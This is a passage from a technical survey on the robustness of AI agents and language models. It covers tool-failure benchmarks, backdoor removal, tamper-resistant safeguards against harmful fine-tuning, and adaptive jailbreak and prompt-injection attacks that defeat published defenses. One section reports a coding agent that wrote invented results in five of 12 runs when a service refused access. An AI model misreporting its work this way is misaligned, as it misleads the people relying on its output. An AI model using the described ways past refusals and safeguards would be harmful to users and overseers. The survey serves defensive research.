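Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench from 199 tasks in five existing benchmarks and ran 21 models on it. Their 22 perturbations produce 3,522 perturbed tests, since some perturbations don't fit every task. Fixed rules score the tool calls, so no language model acts as a judge. The four classes take their names from the mathematical description of reinforcement learning:

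- Observation (four perturbations) covers typos in the request and rewordings of the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions.
- Action (six) adds wrong tools to the list. In five of the six, the extra tool has the same name as the correct one.
- Reward (six) means misleading information about tools. The agent's actual reward doesn't change. For example, the user asks for a cheap option, and a wrong tool has "Budget" in its name although its description lists a higher cost.
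- Transition (six) covers runtime errors. The agent's first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the agent gets one more turn to respond.

Extra tools mostly lower scores by 10 to 20 points, which is more than typos do but less than the runtime errors and misleading tool information reported in the first section. In one test, a user asked for an account balance and supplied the access code. The model made the right call, but when the call timed out, it asked the user for the code again instead of repeating the call.

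Larger models did not have smaller gaps between clean and perturbed accuracy. Runtime errors lowered the score of LoopTool, a model trained for tool use, by 29.6 points in the version with 8 billion weights and 39.6 points in the version with 32 billion. The larger version still averaged higher accuracy on perturbed tasks (50.8% against 47.6%) because its clean accuracy was higher. The only closed commercial model tested was OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, so these results don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

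### Some of the losses come from the scoring

Two of the six "reward" perturbations break the rule that the right answer must stay the same. They add a copy of the correct tool with an abbreviated name, then count only the copy as correct. In one example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the perturbation adds `cou_info.cap` to a list that already contains `country_info.capital`. A model that calls the original tool, which was the right answer before the change, gets no credit.

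These two perturbations cause the largest losses in the class. o4-mini scored 70.9% on clean tasks, between 55% and 61% on the four other "reward" perturbations, and only 10% and 11% on these two. The average loss of about 40 points therefore overstates how susceptible the models are to misleading information.

Runtime errors raise a similar problem, because the scoring gives credit only for repeating the correct call, regardless of the error message. The table compares o4-mini with two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one trained on clean examples and one on perturbed examples.

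| Error on the first call | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-3B, clean training | Qwen2.5-3B, perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Unreadable response | 66.8% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Timeout | 62.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Server error | 61.3% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Response in the wrong format | 52.3% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Invalid or expired credentials | 9.5% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Too many requests | 7.0% | 7.0% | 19.1% |

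An agent that stops and tells the user when its credentials have expired has arguably done the right thing, since repeating the call would normally fail again, but AgentRobustBench counts this as a failure. An agent that waits after "too many requests" may also be acting sensibly. These two tool errors account for most of o4-mini's average loss of 27.6 points. It loses only four to ten points on timeouts, server errors and unreadable responses.

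### Training on altered text helps with runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues' training recipe, ToolRL-DR, applies domain randomization to tool use. It builds on ToolRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct tool names and parameters. The researchers replaced ToolRL's roughly 4,000 clean training examples with perturbed ones, spread evenly over the 16 observation, action and reward perturbations. They left out runtime errors, which can't be written into a fixed training example because they happen only after the agent makes a call.

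| Measure | Clean training | Perturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy across all perturbations | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Gap, typos and rewordings | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Gap, extra tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Gap, misleading tool information | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Gap, runtime errors | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The gap for runtime errors was 27% smaller than after clean training, although the agent never encountered these errors in training. Clean training had itself widened this gap compared with the original model. The gap for extra tools did not shrink, even though the agent's training included them. The researchers suggest that telling apart tools with the same name depends more on the model's capacity than on its training data.

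Unlike NoisyAgent, this recipe worked without any clean examples. A version with about half clean examples reached almost the same accuracy under perturbation, at 46.1%. The perturbations here change the text around a single tool call, so the agent still has a good chance of success, which it doesn't have when a series of tools fails during a long task.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement on runtime errors to persistence. They sorted the responses in all 1,194 runtime-error tests by whether the agent made another call and whether it was correct:

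| Response to the error | Clean training | Perturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

The agent with perturbed training gave up 140 fewer times than the agent with clean training. After clean training, 47% of the agent's calls following an error were correct. At that rate, the 140 additional calls would account for about 66 of the 106 additional successes. Much of the gain therefore came from persistence, but the agent's calls also became somewhat more accurate.

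The counts don't show why altered text made the agent more persistent. They also don't show whether the agent learned to recover from errors or just to keep calling tools whatever happens, because the benchmark always rewards another correct call. About a fifth of the improvement came from the test with invalid credentials, where calling again is a doubtful strategy. Adding errors after which the agent should stop would distinguish recovery from mere persistence.

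An agent may also give up if a tool keeps failing. When the researchers repeated the timeout on up to three calls in a row, the accuracy of the agent with clean training fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not report this test for the agent with perturbed training.

A further experiment gives cleaner evidence that robustness to some classes of perturbation carries over to others. An agent trained only on observation and action perturbations scored 23.0% on misleading tool information, compared with 18.8% after clean training. A training set of the same size that also included examples of misleading information raised the score to 30.3%. Training without those examples therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement over clean training.

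The training method matters as well as the data. A supervised version of ToolRL, trained to imitate correct calls instead of learning by trial and error, scored 59.8% on clean tasks but at most 3.5% after any runtime error. Imitating only successful calls gave the model no practice in handling failed ones. *PALADIN*, described in the first section, avoids this by giving the model examples of recoveries to imitate.

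### The same error can lead to different responses

An agent's response to an error also depends on how the error reaches it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) changed how errors were delivered without changing any model's weights. They classified errors by how the agent should respond. It should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the call if the error names an invalid value, and stop and tell the user if the service denies permission.

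Normally an error appears in the conversation as an ordinary tool result. When errors appeared this way, five of six models retried a call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Woo and colleagues then removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note attached to the user's request. With this change, the same five models responded correctly to temporary failures and invalid values almost every time.

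This form had a serious side effect on the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note made no difference, and the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases. It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed exchange.

The researchers therefore tested a form that keeps the failed call in the conversation and puts the note in a new user message with a sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should work. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of unfixable errors with the normal form, 2% when the failed call was missing, and 100% with the new form. On errors inserted into real coding sessions, the new form raised the share of correct responses by 34 points over the normal form for both models tested, to 55.6% and 57.8%. The guidance tells the model what to do, so these tests measure how well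 it follows a hint rather than whether it can diagnose a failure.

Woo and colleagues built software that recognizes errors from their wording, then chooses and adds a hint automatically. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with tool failures, it raised the success rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. Qwen3-8B's success rate after temporary failures rose from 3% to 43%. The software gave the right hint for only 29.8% of the visible errors, and a comparison system that always knew the type of error scored 17 to 19 points higher than the software. On 24 longer tasks, some with silently corrupted data, the software made no measurable difference.

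Better delivery can also stop an agent from making up results. In a small test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the software, the agent wrote a file of invented results in five of 12 runs. With it, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote such a file.

These gains are as large as many of the gains from training, and changing a message takes much less work than retraining a model. A fair test of a training method should therefore use the same error format before and after training, and ideally compare the trained agent with an untrained one that gets better error messages. The findings also suggest that training with fixed messages is risky. Wu and colleagues used a single sentence for every tool failure, so an agent could learn to respond to that sentence without learning to handle failures that look different. Varying the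 wording and placement of errors in training, as well as their frequency, would make this less likely.

### When retrying does damage

Most of these experiments treat retrying a failed tool call as harmless. In real use, a tool may carry out an action but lose the connection before confirming it. If an agent issues a refund and the request times out, retrying may pay the customer twice, while assuming the first attempt worked may leave the customer without a refund.

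*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) used recorded tool calls from language models to test whether a system would repeat an action after crashing partway through it or receiving the same request twice. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Of the 200 tests, three simpler versions of the software each repeated the action in 117, while the full version never repeated it. The full version gave every action a fixed identifier, so the receiving system could ignore repeats, and kept a record of what it had started and finished.

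Xu also tested the software without the step that checks the receiving system after a crash. No action ran twice, but in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. The full version resolved these cases but ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version.

A language model can't reliably tell from an error message whether an action went through, because a timeout looks the same either way. Training can teach an agent to check a booking or a balance before trying again, but only if the simulator sometimes completes an action and then reports a failure. Amazon's simulator never does this, so always retrying carries no penalty. Woo and colleagues recommend encouraging retries only for calls that just read data, calls that are safe to repeat, and systems that reliably filter out duplicates.

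## What is gained by perturbing a model's weights and internal activations?

Perturbing a model's weights and internal activations during training can prepare it for failures whose triggers nobody has found, and for changes made to the model after training. In experiments, such training has made language models harder to jailbreak, removed hidden behaviors and helped agents keep working after compression. It has done much less to stop people from retraining a released model to be harmful.

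A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a secret keyword might make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. A developer who doesn't know the keyword is unlikely to find it by trying inputs, but the harmful behavior depends on the model's activations, which the developer can search directly.

Weights also change after training. Developers compress models by pruning, which removes weights or whole groups of them, or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and fine-tune it on other data.

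| Training method | What the developer perturbs | What a good result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware minimization | All weights, slightly, in the most damaging direction | Accuracy on new, ordinary data |
| Latent adversarial training | Activations, in the most damaging direction | Resistance to attacks and triggers absent from training |
| Policy perturbation | An agent's activations, at random | Task success after compression or internal noise |
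| Tamper-resistant training | Weights, through simulated fine-tuning | Survival of a safeguard under later fine-tuning |

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Two sets of weights can fit the training data about equally well but differ in how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. Suppose a network with one weight has a sharp minimum and a flat one. At distance $d$ from the minimum, the loss is $100d^2$ for the sharp one and $0.01+d^2$ for the flat one. Ordinary training favors the sharp minimum because the loss there is 0 instead of 0.01. But if the weight may shift by up to 0.1, the worst loss is 1 near the sharp minimum and only 0.02 near the flat one.

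Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, therefore minimize the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights $w$:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)$$

Each update approximates this in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights and move a distance $\rho$ uphill, which gives the perturbation $\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\nabla L(w)/\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert$.
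2. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights, return to the original weights and update them with that gradient:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The method needs two gradient computations per update instead of one, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs. Sharpness-aware minimization still lowered a WideResNet's best clean error rate from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.8% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

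A model can be robust to changes in its weights but not to changes in its inputs. Suppose a linear model with weights (3, 4) answers "cat" when its score is above zero. The input (1, 0) has a score of 3. The smallest change that flips the answer has length 3 if made to the weights, or 0.6 if made to the input. Doubling both weights raises the smallest weight change to 6 but leaves the smallest input change at 0.6.

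### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training looks for damaging changes in the activations partway through a network. If the early layers turn an input $x$ into activations $f(x)$, and the later layers $g$ turn these into an answer, the objective is:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This search is much cheaper than a search over text because activations are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels.

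*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) gives a second reason to attack activations. Deeper layers represent an input more compactly and abstractly, so a small change there may produce a failure that would otherwise need a very specific prompt. A search for such changes can also reach activations that no real input produces. This helps cover unknown failures, but may also mean training against failures that could never happen.

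Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in a ResNet-50, then trained it further on clean images with one of three perturbations: worst-case pixel changes, worst-case activation changes or random activation changes. They tested the networks on clean images, on images with the triggers and on 18 types of attack not used in training. Worst-case activation changes produced the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and each kind of robustness. Most networks trained with worst-case pixel changes became more vulnerable to the 18 attacks.

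The results on text were less consistent. One experiment tried to remove eight backdoors from Llama-2-7B, either by training with latent attacks or by training with attacks on the token embeddings (the numbers that represent the input tokens). Latent attacks worked better with one dataset but worse with another. Under some settings, both methods strengthened the backdoors.

A developer who knows roughly what the bad behavior looks like can aim the search at it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, look for the activation change that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ most likely, then train the model to refuse despite that change:

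$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

They perturb four layers spread through the network, but only at the positions of the user's request. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting by another language model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
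| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Training the model to withstand activation changes also made it more robust to text attacks, although it saw none in training. The internal attacks also changed the token embeddings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of attacking the deeper layers. The training lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%.

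On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains against GCG attacks. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the network and did better on only one measure.

The protection is still incomplete. The researchers got past the defended Llama-3 model by presenting a harmful request as a history question. A limit on activation changes also doesn't correspond to any fixed limit on input changes. If the early layers magnify a change tenfold, an input change of length 0.1 moves the activations by 1, which is twice an activation limit of 0.5.

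Training with latent attacks was especially useful against backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models with planted triggers and scored their answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. One model scored −12.9 when its trigger was present. Ordinary preference training raised this to −8.7, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7, even though the training didn't use the trigger.

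Latent attacks have also been used in unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. After brief retraining, models regained on average 74.7% of the test performance they had lost through standard unlearning, and 59.9% after unlearning with latent attacks, so much of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

### Perturbing an agent's policy

Compression can harm an agent far more than a model that answers single questions, because one bad action can make a long task fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. When they pruned the least important 20% of channels (individual internal values) in the model's feed-forward layers, its success rate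 on WebShop fell from 57.0% to 2.3%. In one WebShop task, a quantized agent found the right product, then clicked the requested size 12 times and never bought it.

Their method, SPrPO, multiplies each of these channels $h_c$ by a random factor during training:

$$\tilde h_c=(1+\xi_c)\,h_c,\qquad \xi_c\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_c^2)$$

This has the same effect as rescaling the weights that read the channel, so it perturbs weights and activations at once.

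Too much noise makes training unstable. An agent has to write its actions in a strict format, and a perturbed agent may produce commands that the environment can't parse. Training with equal noise on every channel lowered clean accuracy on WebShop to 50.6%. Perturbations in the style of sharpness-aware minimization made performance collapse until their size was reduced considerably.

Wang and colleagues analyze when an update is safe. Let $m$ be the average improvement in reward across perturbations and $s$ its standard deviation. The update helps, or at least does no harm, under a share $1-\beta$ of perturbations if:

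$$m\ge\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}\;s$$

To cover 90% of perturbations, the average improvement must be at least three times the standard deviation. The method therefore reduces the variation by adding less noise to sensitive channels:

$$\sigma_c=\rho\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat S_c}}$$

Here $\hat S_c$ is the squared slope of the training objective with respect to the noise in that channel, and $\hat m$ is a rough estimate of how much the policy can still improve. A channel with four times the $\hat S_c$ gets half the noise. The developer chooses the base strength $\rho$.

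| Change to the finished agent | WebShop, ordinary training | WebShop, SPrPO | ALFWorld, ordinary training | ALFWorld, SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 60.0% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Strong random noise | 18.7% | 30.1% | 65.0% | 75.9% |
| 20% of channels pruned | 2.3% | 12.4% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| 6-bit weights | 45.2% | 55.7% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.6% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 48.1% |

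SPrPO raised success rates by about 4 to 11 points under noise, pruning and 6-bit quantization. On ALFWorld with 6-bit weights, the gain was no larger than the gain in clean accuracy, so the robustness gap didn't shrink. With 4-bit weights, SPrPO showed no clear benefit, and the agent trained with the sharpness-aware method did best on ALFWorld, at 59.6%.

The method's results also depend on its settings. On WebShop, halving $\rho$ removed nearly all the benefit, while raising it by half lowered clean accuracy to 48.3%. Each training step took 67% to 78% longer than ordinary training. These tests perturbed only the agent itself, so they don't measure how it handles a failing tool or an unclear user.

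### Simulating later fine-tuning during training

A person who fine-tunes an open-weight model can move its weights much further than compression does. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put such fine-tuning inside the training loop. Their method is called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR):

1. Start with a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning of dangerous knowledge.
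2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps to undo the safeguard.
3. Measure how badly the safeguard has failed in the copy.
4. Update the original model to reduce that failure, while keeping its other abilities.
5. Repeat with different simulated attacks, for 750 rounds in the main experiments.

If $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, training minimizes:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safeguard}}(a(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{abilities}}(\theta)$$

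Calculating exactly how the original weights affect the fine-tuned copy would take a great deal of compute, so the researchers treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

The choice of safeguard loss also matters. A model trained to make the attacker's loss high learned to disrupt only the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the attacker soon recovered. Training the copy to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous material worked throughout the simulated attack.

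Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. The "after" figures are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU is a standard unlearning method.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% |
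| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% |

TAR kept accuracy near chance after most attacks but lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points on average. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary model. Some fine-tuning settings unlike those in training also weakened the protection.

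### Does the protection last?

Later studies found that these results depend heavily on which fine-tuning researchers test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defense that makes the activations for harmful text resemble random noise. Changing the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data could overturn the original conclusions. Qi and colleagues warn that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

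Safety scores can vary a good deal even when nobody is trying to remove a safeguard. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 checkpoints from fine-tuning on general-purpose data and found that the seed, number of epochs and dataset all affected the scores, often substantially. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, kept the attack the same and ran it for longer. They tested six defenses on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness score.

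A defense may have achieved something even if harmfulness increased. One defense kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in several runs the model also lost general ability, which makes it less useful to an attacker. The six defenses did not include TAR, so the study provides no direct evidence of how TAR would perform under longer fine-tuning.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the weakness to each defense's assumption that the attacker is limited. Some defenses protect the model against weight changes up to a certain size, much as sharpness-aware minimization does. Others, such as TAR, simulate a short attack. But after release the attacker chooses how long to train, and enough training can move the weights beyond the region the defense covers.

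Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appeared to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than any earlier work had tested. According to the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, refusal training fails within a few steps of fine-tuning, TAR withstands hundreds, and data filtering made the biggest improvement. These step counts are only roughly comparable because models, data and batch sizes differ between studies. Filtering works better for specialized knowledge than for general harmful behavior, and it can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

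Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't imply resistance to hostile inputs. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly excluded jailbreaks from the threats TAR should withstand. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than retraining it would take.

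## Why do reported gains often shrink under stronger attacks?

When an attack fails on an input, a stronger one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Suppose an attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images, and the developer reports a robust accuracy of 60%. If a different attack then fools the network on 15 of the remaining 60 images, measured robust accuracy drops to 45%, although the network hasn't changed. Further attacks could lower this figure but not raise it.

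A claim of robustness is easier to refute than to support. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack works. Testing can't show this, but a proof like the one behind randomized smoothing can do so for small changes to an image.

An attack may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the defense. *RAISED* (2026) trains agents to resist prompt injection and tests them with *PISmith*, an automated attacker. In most set-ups the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers don't count these runs as evidence of robustness.

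### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, the slope of the loss, to find a damaging change to the input. A defense can make the gradient useless to these attacks without making the network harder to fool, a problem called gradient masking.

Imagine an image with a single brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1. The network answers "cat" below 0.6 and "dog" above it. The image is a cat with $x=0.5$, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.2, so a brightness of 0.7 fools the network. The network's probability for "cat" is:

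$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(0.6-x)}}$$

Here $k$ sets how confident the network is. The loss is $-\log p$, and its slope is $k(1-p)$. With $k=10$, the probability is 73% and the slope is about 2.7, so an attack that follows the slope soon raises $x$ past 0.6. With $k=10{,}000$, the value of $1-p$ is about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The slope is then zero, so the attack doesn't change the image, and the image counts as robust. But both networks give the same answer at every brightness, so they are equally easy to fool.

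Trying random values of $x$ would soon expose the problem here, but random changes rarely find the worst case in a full-size image.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this effect on a published CIFAR-10 network. Its gradient was zero for almost every color value, so PGD achieved little. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant changed none of its answers but gave a much more accurate measurement. Croce and Hein also designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If $z_y$ is the score of the right class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is:

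$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

With scores of 10 for "cat" (the right answer), 8 for "dog" and 5 for "fox", the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.4.

Overconfidence is only one cause. Athalye and colleagues describe defenses with steps that have no usable slope, defenses that add randomness, and defenses with calculations so long that the slope shrinks to nothing or explodes. Developers can mask gradients without meaning to, so the researchers list some warning signs:

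- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attacker without the network's weights does better than one who has them.
- Random changes find errors that a gradient-based attack misses.
- A much larger budget barely helps the attacker. With no limit at all, the attacker could swap in a different picture, so every attack should succeed.

### Broken defenses in image classification

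Later attacks have broken many defenses. In early work, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, according to Zhang and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenses' developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who knows the whole system, but offered no proofs. Seven depended on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the developers had set. Four of the seven, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, which did not depend on masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

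Reported gains can shrink under stronger attacks even when developers have tested their defenses with adaptive attacks. The share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the recent defenses they selected, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests. Most of the thirteen gave no more protection than an ordinary baseline.

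Developers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than those the developers had tried. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. They also found that many defenses made adversarial training less effective when combined with it. If the training attack often fails to find the network's errors, the network doesn't learn to withstand stronger attacks.

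### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein took a more standardized approach with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and another looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the classifier's answer. The last, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. They tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

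Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a newer type of defense shows why passing it isn't enough. The defense adds a "dummy" output for each class, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. Training steers attacked pictures of cats toward "dummy cat", which the system counts as "cat". AutoAttack tries to make any other output score higher than "cat". The easiest one to raise is usually "dummy cat", which doesn't change the final answer.

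The attack in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lowers both scores at once. On CIFAR-10, it cut the measured robust accuracy of a leading defense of this type from 58.61% to 29.52%, which is still an upper bound on the defense's true robust accuracy.

### The same attack in different software

Even a well-known attack can be weak if it is poorly implemented. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, with the same limit on how often each could run the network. They plotted each network's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Under a strong attack, accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows, which leaves a small area under the curve.

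To score an attack, they compared it with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. Let $\rho$ be the network's clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which these best results leave no image correctly classified. If $A$ is the area under the attack's curve and $A^*$ the area under the best combined curve, the score is:

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*}$$

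Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\epsilon_0$ is 10. An attack that does nothing then has an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and scores 0%. If the best combined area is 3, an attack with an area of 6 scores (9 − 6)/(9 − 3), or 50%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the comparison did better, since all of them might miss the true worst case.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report finding five programming errors and very different results from different versions of the same attack. Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They say such differences often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A developer who happened to use the weaker version could report a much more robust network without having improved it.

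### The Attacker Moves Second

Research on language models has repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on fixed lists of attacks or on searches that didn't account for the defense. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defense and gave it far more computation, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

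Three of the defenses, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, work by training the model. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case tested and reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers. Against Meta-SecAlign, the researchers used a search in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising injections. The search reached a 96% attack success rate on AgentDojo, compared with the 2% reported in the original paper.

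The table compares this search with a standard static attack on AgentDojo. The search could make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 tasks. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and PIGuard is a separate detector.

| Model and defense | Static attack success | Adaptive search success | Median attempts before a success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no defense | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
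| Llama-3.3-70B with PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 30.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defense | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76.3% |

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how static tests can mislead. The static attack never succeeded against it, but the search succeeded on three quarters of the tasks. PIGuard resisted attacks better than most defenses, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agents completed.

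Nasr and colleagues say the trained defenses failed because they were trained on fixed sets of attacks. These sets are small, so a model can learn to resist the attacks in them without learning to resist the new ones a real attacker will try. In image classification, the only training that has produced meaningful robustness searches for new attacks as the network changes, and the robustness covers only the types of attack it searches for.

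This explanation fits StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which build their training injections from templates. Circuit Breakers also failed under stronger attacks, but the explanation fits it less well because it trains on harmful answers rather than on a list of jailbreaks.

### Do later defenses hold up better?

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* supports the diagnosis. It tested several versions of Qwen3-4B on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using an attack search based on the one by Nasr and colleagues. The search succeeded on 23 tasks with the original model and still succeeded on 20 after reinforcement learning against only static attacks. Training on varied attacks from an automated attacker reduced this to seven. The full method, RETA, also trains the agent to check its actions against the user's request, and the search succeeded on three tasks.

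Six adaptive attacks had average success rates against RETA of 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the attacks were not very strong. They averaged only 32.1% and 14.2% against the same models with no defense, even though the researchers had picked tasks on which those models were already vulnerable. The same attacks averaged 12.5% and 5.0% against Meta-SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues broke on 96% of tasks. The base models differ, so this comparison is rough, but attacks that usually fail without a defense are a poor test of one. PIPETTE's low attack success rates on Llama-8B should be read with the same caution.

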